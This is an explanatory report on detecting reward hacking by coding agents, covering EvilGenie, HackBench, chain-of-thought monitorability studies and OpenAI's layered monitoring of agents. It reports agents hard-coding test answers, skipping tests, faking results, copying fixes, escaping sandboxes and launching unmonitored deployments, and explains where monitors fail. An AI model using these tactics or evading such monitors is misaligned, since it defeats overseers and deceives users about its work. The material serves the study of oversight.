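Gabor and colleagues compared three of the checks on the same runs in EvilGenie, an environment they built. It contains 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Nearly all have an honest solution, but nine are "ambiguous", meaning that the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. An agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it can edit all four files. For the first check, the researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, as hidden tests. The second check looked for edited or deleted test files. The third used a model that was given the problem and the final solution. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

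The three commercial agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 unambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded test cases in 0.7% of runs, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Agents seem much more likely to cheat when the tests are unfair, although nine problems is a tiny sample.

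Edit detection did badly. It missed every hack by Codex and Claude Code because neither touched the test files. Gemini CLI edited the test script in one run, which the researchers counted as a hack, and deleted it in several others after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. These were the only runs the detector flagged, and all of their solutions were correct.

Hidden tests were better but noisy. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks and three were "heuristic" solutions, which exploit patterns in the tests without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every hidden test.

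GPT-5, among the better judges, raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks on the unambiguous problems. On the ambiguous ones, it raised two false alarms and missed two known hacks. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so when an agent deliberately matched the wrong answer, it could look like an honest mistake. A model that reviews diffs should therefore get the tests as well as the code.

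These results are based on only 12 known hacks, and the researchers only spot-checked the runs that no detector flagged. Gabor and colleagues think contest problems are easier to judge than large codebases, which is consistent with the monitors' much lower recall on SWE-bench. For a company that reviews pull requests to a real product, the SWE-bench figures are probably the better guide.

In three runs, Claude Code hard-coded some test cases and still failed the visible tests. A filter that examines only passing runs would miss these runs. For this reason, *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones.

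The May 2026 version of EvilGenie also covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro, and runs them and seven older models in the same agent program. It found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, but it did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. The problems stay the same while models improve, so reward hacking may have shifted to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

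### Why read-only tests lead to special cases

Making tests read-only blocks the easiest shortcut, which is editing the test, but an agent can still make a failing test pass without fixing the bug. For example, if the failure message shows that `half_price(5.35)` returned 2.67 when the test expected 2.68, the agent can write a special case that returns 2.68 for that input.

Zhong and colleagues reversed all test edits before scoring. This worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop special-casing or rigged comparisons. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it also made the agents worse at the ordinary SWE-bench tasks, presumably because they lost useful information about what the code should do.

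Special-casing may be more common than tampering, even where agents can edit tests. An automated review in *The Verification Horizon* found test tampering in 3.69% of training runs by Qwen-Turbo, an Alibaba model, tampering with the test runner or its surroundings in 8.25%, and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. The overfitting category is broad, and an automated review can misjudge individual runs, but the gap is large.

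The switch has a drawback for the shop, because a special case stays in the product until someone finds it, whereas restoring a tampered test undoes the damage. Making the tests read-only is still worthwhile because it keeps them trustworthy for the next change, and because searching the program for test values, or running a hidden test with a different price, has a good chance of finding the special case.

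### What the diff leaves out

A reviewer can see a suspicious line in a diff and still not know whether it is a hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built by a non-profit AI research group. Each type has its own flawed grading program, and a secure grader provides the comparison. The types differ greatly in what they leave behind in the code:

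- One flawed grader accepts any program with a particular string in a comment. The comment is in plain view, but it looks meaningless to a reviewer who doesn't know the grader.
- Another computes the expected answer from the same input that it passes to the program, so the program can swap that input for one with a known answer. The diff contains code that alters its input, which plenty of ordinary functions also do.
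- A third tests too few cases. The diff contains nothing except a program with a bug.

In the third case, a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the agent exploited the gap or made a mistake. EleutherAI ran into this problem when it treated the difference between the flawed and secure graders' scores as a sign of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks in one training run were honest attempts with bugs.

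The set also suggests that a fixed list of forbidden patterns won't be enough. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When not told to look for exploits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B used the new types in about 25% of cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B.

A diff shows only the net result, so it can also omit an abandoned attempt to cheat. Several of the Claude Code runs that began with hard-coded answers went on to attempt a real solution, and if an agent succeeded, its final diff would show no sign of the hard-coding.

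A diff also can't show where a fix came from. In CheatBench's software task, an agent cheats by looking for the existing fix in the project's history instead of working out its own. Phan and colleagues recorded this on 53% of the tasks for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and on none for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *The Verification Horizon* found that Qwen-Turbo retrieved existing solutions in 4.32% of its runs. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs and 47% for runs with test tampering. A copied fix can be correct, leave every test intact and pass all six checks. The evidence of copying is in the commands the agent ran to find the fix.

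## Models that read an agent's actions and reasoning

A script can search an agent's commands for signs of a copied fix, but someone has to think of the trick first and write the search. A language model can read the whole run and compare it with a general description of cheating, so it can catch shortcuts that nobody had listed. But it can also mistake an honest run for cheating or accept the agent's bad excuse for a shortcut.

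### From trajectory to flag

The monitors in this section are mostly ordinary language models that follow a prompt. Take the agent that loosened the 5.35 test. Before a monitor can judge the run, someone has to decide how much of the trajectory to include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, distinguishes three scopes:

| Scope | What the monitor reads | What that includes in the rounding run |
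|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only | Inputs and chain of thought | The request, and whatever the agent wrote about tolerances |
| Action-only | Inputs, tool calls, tool outputs and final output | The failing test, the edited assertion and the claim to have fixed the bug |
| Full-context | Inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and outputs | All of the above |

The prompt then specifies what the monitor should look for. The question can be narrow, such as whether the agent made the tests pass without correcting the program, or broad, such as whether the agent did anything its user would object to. The broad question covers more kinds of misbehaviour, but it leaves more to the monitor's judgement and requires information about what the user asked for and allowed.

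A monitor's output can be a yes or no, or a score. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks in a simulated workspace, and a monitor gave each result a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

A task is flagged when its score reaches a chosen threshold. In that exercise, 34 tasks scored 3 or higher, and 13.62% scored 1 or 2. Flagging every score above 0 would have given a team roughly 7,400 cases to read instead of 34.

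The invented monitor from the first section, which flagged 65 of 1,000 runs, shows what moving the threshold does. Suppose it scores runs from 0 to 10 and the 65 flags came from a threshold of 7:

| Threshold | Bad runs flagged (of 20) | Good runs flagged (of 980) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 196 | 95% | 20% | 9% |
| 7 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% | 25% |
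| 9 | 10 | 8 | 50% | 0.8% | 56% |

The monitor tells runs apart equally well in all three rows, so a published recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

People have to label some runs by hand to fill in such a table for a real monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives. It then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed, using examples people had found by hand. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some. The estimate of misses may also be too low, since people are likely to find the more obvious cheating.

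### GPT-4o watches a stronger agent

Most later work on reading an agent's reasoning builds on *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They monitored a reasoning model during its training. It was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini. In each task, the model had to add a feature to a codebase so that all the unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a simple prompt to look for signs that the agent had hacked or skipped tests without writing working code.

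During training, the agent found two shortcuts that worked in nearly every environment. One used a bug that let the agent's program exit before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the test framework skip tests. Training rewarded both shortcuts, so they spread quickly until the researchers fixed the flaws. Each shortcut left a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find the cases with a text search and use them as an answer key.

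GPT-4o received the same prompt under two conditions. It read only tool calls and final outputs in the first, and also read the chain of thought in the second.

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both shortcuts | 60% | 95% |
| Approximate precision, both shortcuts | 81% | 77% |

Baker and colleagues call the second monitor a "CoT monitor" (short for chain of thought), but it also saw the agent's actions, so it was a full-context monitor in the Astra card's terms. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding reasoning to actions, not how well a monitor works from reasoning alone.

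Most of the difference comes from the early exit. The action-only monitor missed 60% of these cases even though the exit command was in the code. That may be because programs call exit functions for many ordinary reasons, and a sentence in the agent's reasoning about avoiding the tests makes the purpose clear.

The precision figures are less informative. The monitors looked for any misbehaviour, but the text search used to grade them recognised only two kinds, so a correct flag for any other kind counted as a false alarm. A monitor that caught more of those other kinds would score lower, so the drop from 81% to 77% needn't mean that reading the reasoning caused more real false alarms. The recall figures also cover only the two kinds, which were simple enough for a text search to find, and nobody knows what share of subtler misbehaviour the monitor caught.

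The monitor did catch some cheating. In tasks with weak tests, the agent wrote stubs, which are placeholder functions with no real content. The agent also altered libraries that the tests depended on, or made local copies of whole libraries such as pandas to replace their checking functions. It recovered reference solutions from compiled files that someone had forgotten to remove, and it wrote code that read the expected answers out of the test files. In one case, the agent noted that the tests checked only a certain function and that a real solution would be hard, then made a `verify` function always return true.

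People on the team noticed the early exit at about the same time as the monitor detected it, but the monitor flagged the skipped tests first. The researchers say they came across few hacks that the monitor had missed. They call this impression anecdotal, and it probably can't be more than that, because the monitor was their main way of finding hacks.

Baker and colleagues also explain why a model would write down a plan to cheat. Training favours chains of thought that lead to rewarded answers, and the model learned to write from human text. Once it has written that a task looks hard and that it might skip some tests, the hack becomes a more natural continuation than an honest repair:

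P(hack | chain of thought) > P(genuine fix | chain of thought)

Writing about the hack therefore helps the model carry it out. This argument holds only if the model needs the text, since an agent that can find and apply a shortcut without working it out in words has no such reason to mention it. The paper's second experiment, in which the monitor's verdict was part of the training reward, concerns a different threat, that training itself teaches the model to leave the plan out.

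### Measuring monitorability

Two tricks by one agent can't show how far reasoning can be relied on in general. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, with 24 environments between them, to measure this property. They take three forms:

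- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers can measure some property of the result reliably, such as whether a coding agent hacked its reward, and the monitor has to predict it.

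Many of the environments don't involve code, and some involve no misbehaviour, so an average over the suite doesn't estimate how much test tampering a monitor would catch.

The suite's score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because its false-positive rate is 1. One that flags a random share *p* of runs scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. The invented monitor with a threshold of 7 scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. With a threshold of 4, it scores 0.95 × 0.80, which is also 0.76, although its precision falls from 25% to 9%. Because the score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are, it is useful for comparing models, but a company can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect.

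OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Exceptions included a test of whether reasoning reveals a tendency to agree too readily with the user, where monitorability was very low. Two large reinforcement learning runs caused no meaningful decline in monitorability, though that is a small sample.

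Reasoning length also matters when a company chooses a model. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and found that a small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation, or the slight loss of capability, a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern.

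More capable models were generally better monitors, and they improved when they reasoned more. In tests on o4-mini, this improvement was faster when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. So extra reasoning appears to help a monitor less if it sees only the agent's actions, as most monitors of hosted agents do.

OpenAI also tried questioning the agent after the task, for example asking whether it had done "something sketchy". This made monitoring easier, especially for models that had reasoned little during the task. The benefit was smaller when the monitor read only the agent's reply and not the new chain of thought behind it. A company without access to the reasoning can still question the agent, but it should expect a smaller benefit.

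### Less to read from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card compares the two models on the December suite plus three newer environments, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both.

| Scope | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning-only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at greater lengths |
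| Full-context | Significantly lower at most output lengths |
| Action-only | Consistently higher |

Across the suite, monitors that could read reasoning still did substantially better than action-only monitors, though the advantage was smaller than Baker and colleagues found, at least for this model.

Reasoning-only scores declined mostly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly so. The difference was greatest at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. Among longer chains of similar length, the score gap largely closed in three environments, including Impossible Coding Tasks.

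Wording accounts for some of the rest. In the shorter chains of thought from Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not necessarily with a deliberate attempt to hide anything. In a set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, and longer reasoning did not help reveal the patient's influence.

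Only part of Astra's higher action-only score reflects a real improvement. Astra improved in two environments, where its final answers acknowledged the researchers' hint more often. In Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra scored higher because the monitor raised false alarms over Sol's honest runs, some of which contained suspicious steps. In a sabotage environment, Astra scored higher because it was worse at concealing the violation.

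Astra can also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning at all. According to the card, AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the explanation for why agents write down their plans. If an agent can find a shortcut without written reasoning, it may write little or nothing before taking it, and a full-context monitor then has no advantage over an action-only one.

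A chain of thought is also weaker evidence if the model can shape it on request. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long. At the time, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer chains are harder to control, so these rates can't be fairly compared with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Astra also sometimes evaded monitors when researchers told it to.

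How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning depends on the misbehaviour. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that a monitor can detect highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. Deliberately poor work is hard to identify from actions alone, because it could be a mistake. A loosened assertion is closer to the first kind, but a subtle bug left in on purpose belongs to the second, so a monitor that sees only actions has little evidence that it was deliberate.

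OpenAI also argues that Astra misbehaves less, citing the Codex exercise, in which Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. But according to the card, OpenAI determined misalignment in this exercise by judging the chain of thought, which had become less informative. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a change in what Astra wrote rather than in what it did. The improvement is probably real, because acts as conspicuous as deleting cloud data are hard to overlook, but its size is uncertain.

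### When reasoning made the monitor worse

In late 2026, a simulation by AISI produced the opposite of the 2025 result. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

| | Recall from actions | Recall from actions and reasoning |
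|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as monitor, OpenAI training run, 2025 | 60% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra as monitor, AISI simulation, 2026 | 81% | 49% |

The table shows that adding reasoning can't be assumed to help, but its two rows differ in agent, monitor, task and type of misbehaviour, so they don't establish a trend.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. If both percentages are simple shares of the same set, rounded to a whole percent, the set must have had at least 37 records to produce both. Even with only 37 records, a 32-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, unless many of the records were near-copies of one another. The simulation involved no real systems, and one scenario isn't enough to show how often the effect would occur elsewhere.

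A more serious gap is that Exame reports only miss rates, not false alarm rates, and the miss rates fit two explanations. The reasoning may have made the monitor more lenient with every run, good or bad. If so, false alarms would have fallen too, and a lower threshold might recover much of the lost recall. Or the reasoning may have made the monitor worse at telling good runs from bad, which changing the threshold can't fix.

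AISI raises the risk of correlated failures, since models from one family may share blind spots. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra presumably share much of their training and might classify the same conduct as acceptable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same monitor caught 81% of the violations when it read only the actions. Shared blind spots would have to affect how the monitor responds to the agent's reasoning, for example by making arguments in a familiar style especially convincing to it.

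Persuasion seems more likely to be the main cause. The full reasoning includes the agent's justification for its actions, and a monitor may accept that justification without checking it against what the agent did. The monitors in ImpossibleBench made this mistake in some of the runs they missed. Exame also recounts experiments from April 2025 in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention the hint. The experiments used test questions, not coding tasks, but they show that a model can write a chain of thought supporting a conclusion it reached for another reason.

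The artificial setting may also have contributed. In a different AISI evaluation, described in the GPT-6 Astra card, the agent often considered in its reasoning whether its environment was simulated. A monitor given reasoning such as "none of this is real" might report no violation. This explanation is speculative, but anyone with the transcripts could easily check it.

Giving the same reasoning to a monitor from another company would test the family explanation. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction that AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Until someone runs that test, a company has some reason to choose a monitor from a different model family than its agent, but no measurement of how much it would gain.

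Other evidence from the same models is more favourable to monitors that read everything. In OpenAI's adversarial tests of GPT-6 Astra, a specialised monitor with the full trajectory missed almost nothing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model is better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, and adds that monitors with both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Thezvi concludes that reading the chain of thought has, or will soon have, little value where it matters. That goes somewhat further than the published results, which suggest that a full-context monitor can be excellent or poor depending on its prompt, the task and perhaps its relation to the agent.

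One easy precaution is to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full context, and to flag a run if either monitor flags it. In the AISI simulation, this pair would have caught at least 81% of violations, because the action-only monitor caught that many by itself. At least 32% of all violations were caught by the action-only monitor but missed by the full-context one. In the 2025 experiment, adding the action-only monitor would have helped very little, because it caught almost nothing that the full-context monitor missed. The drawback of using both is that the pair raises every false alarm that either monitor would raise.

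### One command among hundreds

Longer runs are harder to monitor. Suppose a monitor judges commands one at a time and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. In a run with 263 legitimate commands and one bad one, it would raise about 2.6 false alarms on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁶³, or about 93%. A monitor that reads the whole run at once has to find the few relevant lines in a very long text, and may have to connect steps that are far apart.

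*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark for testing monitors on runs of this length. In it, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 work on 13 machine-learning research tasks, such as training a model to the best possible score. The agents read, write and run code through a terminal, so the runs resemble long coding sessions. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a hack. The longest run has 1,901 commands, and the most hacked commands in any run is 383.

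Of the 169 runs, 41 contain natural hacks, which the agents committed unprompted. The researchers couldn't collect enough of these, because agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it and the hacks they found were of only a few types. So they made 128 synthetic cases:

1. They took a real run.
2. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that carried out a hack from a list of eight types, such as faking results, training on test data or reporting only favourable outcomes.
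3. GLM-5.2 then changed later outputs wherever the inserted commands would have affected them, and left everything else alone.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether each insertion was a hack and whether the later outputs were consistent with it. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed. The researchers know which commands they added, so they can label hacks command by command.

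Many of these hacks look harmless in isolation. Researchers routinely report a model's best checkpoint, or saved version, so an agent that does the same is hacking only if the task required the final checkpoint. Searching for suspicious words won't catch this, and the monitor has to compare the agent's report with an instruction given hundreds of commands earlier.

The monitor reads a transcript with numbered commands and returns the numbers of the commands it classifies as hacks. For each run, the researchers calculate precision and recall by counting commands instead of whole runs, and combine them into F1 as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). They then average each of the three scores over the runs.

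| Monitor | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

These scores measure whether a monitor locates a hack, which is a stricter test than detecting one. A monitor that detects a problem but names the neighbouring command gets no credit. The averages still allow a rough estimate of detection. A run adds to average recall only if the monitor named at least one of its hacked commands, so Claude Opus 5 must have done that in at least 72.6% of runs.

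The scores don't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent, because all 169 runs contain a hack. A program that answered "hacked" every time would have perfect detection. Before using any of these models, a company would need to know the false-positive rate on clean runs of the same length, and the arithmetic above suggests that long runs do the most harm by raising that rate.

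The way the researchers built the benchmark probably raises scores on natural hacks and lowers them on synthetic ones. They found candidate natural hacks by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen transcripts in eight pieces. The benchmark leaves out hacks that this screen missed, so its natural cases are easier than a fair sample would be. In the synthetic cases, the surrounding reasoning comes from the original run, before the hack existed, so it is unlikely to contain a plan for the hack. The monitor therefore lacks the kind of evidence that was so useful to GPT-4o in 2025.

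GLM-5.2 wrote the synthetic hacks and was the worst of the eight monitors at finding hacks. This may be because a model overlooks its own kind of misbehaviour, but GLM-5.2 may equally be the weakest monitor overall.

Li and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, one by Martin and Roger and one by Jotautaitė and colleagues, which found that existing benchmarks may overestimate how well monitors work because their runs are short and their hacks too similar. The 95% recall from 2025 may also be too high, because it was measured on two simple tricks that appeared repeatedly, and the monitor only had to flag the run, not identify the command.

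A monitor's flag is easier to act on if it correctly locates the hack. A reviewer told only that a million-character transcript contains a hack still has to find it, and one directed to the wrong command may dismiss a correct alarm. Splitting the transcript into pieces gave the best recall in the researchers' pilot study, but a hack whose steps fall in different pieces may look innocent in each. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's system includes investigative agents that can go through the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to look at it.

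## How deployed monitoring passes a case from software to people

The investigative agents that Business Today mentions are part of a larger system that OpenAI described in a blog post on 29 October 2026. Checks that use little compute run first, more compute-intensive checks run on the remaining cases, and people see very few cases. NDTV Profit and Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *OpenAI*, summarise the post stage by stage.

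### One run through the stages

Suppose OpenAI tests a new model on the shop's rounding bug, in a sandbox that should have no internet access. The agent finds a way out, downloads a later version of the shop's code and copies the corrected function. All 214 tests pass. The run is invented, but the stages are OpenAI's:

| Stage | What goes in | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
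| Activation probes | The model's internal states | Whether the activity might be a concern | Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Whether the agent deceived someone, acted without authorisation or manipulated an evaluation | Suspicious cases |
| Investigating agents | The agent's full history, the purpose of the task, and the results of code they run themselves | What happened, and how much it matters | A reconstructed case |
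| Cross-check | That case, network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | Whether a person needs to know | An alert or a report |
| Human responders | The alert, the evidence and the affected systems | Whether to stop the run | A pause or a dismissal |

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the probes run at every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates. In the example, they might react when the agent starts looking for a way out of the sandbox. A probe doesn't explain what the agent did, so the next stage has to read the text.

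Like the monitors in the previous section, the reviewer is a language model that follows a prompt. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted. For internal Codex traffic and frontier training, it reads the run at each compaction (when a summary replaces earlier messages) and at the end of each turn. A turn can last hours, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In the example, the reviewer would detect a successful download in an environment that should be offline.

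The investigating agent can open transcripts from earlier context windows and write and run code in an isolated environment. It also checks what the evaluation was for, which matters because OpenAI regularly has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its sandboxes to test containment. A model that made the same download during one of those tests would be following instructions.

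There are two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for incidents that may require intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or entering a system without authorisation. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger. The invented run would interest the security investigator because of the escape and the alignment investigator because of the copied fix. If the agent had stayed in the sandbox and loosened the assertion, the case would probably have gone only to the alignment investigator.

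For sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation. The transcript shows that the agent received a file, but may not show where it came from. Network logs could show whether the request went to the open internet or an approved internal server answered it. If an internal server answered, the agent did not escape, although copying the fix would still be cheating. Workloads that skip this stage rely on the security investigator, which can alert responders directly. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns.

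This evidence is useful only if the agent couldn't change it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend storing transcripts in tamper-proof form, such as in write-once storage. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

### Why the first stage flags so much

OpenAI tuned the probes to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms. The invented monitor from the previous section shows why this can work. With its threshold at 4, it flagged 19 of 20 bad runs and 196 of 980 good ones. A second model can read all 215 flagged runs, which is more than a person would want to read. A random 5% sample of the 785 unflagged runs adds about 39 more.

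Suppose the reviewer has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first stage's. It would flag about 15 bad runs and 12 good ones. Used alone on all 1,000 runs, the same reviewer would flag 16 bad runs and 49 good ones. So the first stage cuts false alarms by about three quarters and loses roughly one bad run. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a run that looks odd to one model may well look odd to another, and the reduction in false alarms would then be smaller.

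The calculation also shows why the first stage needs high recall, since later stages can't recover a case that never reached them. The exception is the random 5% sample, which gives the reviewer a chance to find cases the probes miss. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

A run that the probes miss has a one-in-twenty chance of being in that sample. If a new kind of misbehaviour appeared in 45 runs and the probes missed all of them, the chance that the sample contained at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. The reviewer would still have to recognise it. The sample can therefore reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the probes keep missing, but it offers little protection against a rare event that causes harm the first time it happens.

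The reviewer, a more expensive model, reads all internal Codex and frontier reinforcement learning traffic without the probes screening it first. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes flag so much of this traffic that screening saves little, or that they miss too much for OpenAI to trust them with its riskiest work.

A security team needs a few reliable alerts quickly, while researchers can wait and benefit from a large collection of minor cases. It makes sense to give each group its own investigator, because a single investigator with one threshold would serve one of the groups badly.

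### Which runs the system covers

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on frontier training and internal deployments of frontier models. It didn't monitor all of the training and use that involved tools. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in the evaluations where the incident began.

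OpenAI announced a broader requirement on 18 August. Monitoring became mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covered every use with tools. By November, OpenAI was reporting that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. The position in late 2026 was roughly this:

| Use | What OpenAI monitors | Who can receive an urgent alert |
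|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Security and training teams, at any hour for frontier training |
| Evaluations | Every evaluation of those models | OpenAI's responders, in working hours |
| Internal Codex | All traffic | Nobody by page, because paging is off |
| Other internal use | All deployments with tools | OpenAI's responders, in working hours |
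| External use | Use with tools of models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold | The user, and the customer's security team if it has set up alerts |

Diario TI reports coverage of "most" workloads for somewhat weaker models (those OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking). This seems to fall short of the August requirement, so some of the work may still have been unfinished in October.

In external monitoring, OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Enterprise customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their security software. The customer is therefore responsible for responding, and a company that buys the service needs to decide who will read the alerts.

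Coverage also depends on which interface a customer's software uses to reach OpenAI's models. The system monitors requests with tools sent through the Responses API but not through the older Chat Completions, so a company that built its own coding agent on Chat Completions gets no such monitoring from OpenAI. The monitor can also have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data.

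A monitor may not read all traffic, even when a rule covers all of it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. METR examined the version of the system in use until 21 July, before the expansion. OpenAI's own figure for internal coding traffic is about 99.9%, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. The two figures may not conflict, because they count different traffic, and coding traffic is only part of agent traffic.

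Agents can also start work that the monitoring system doesn't cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI was monitoring an agent but not the new deployment the agent launched. OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to terminate workloads that don't meet this requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

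### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's August post also includes a rule for the most serious flags. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

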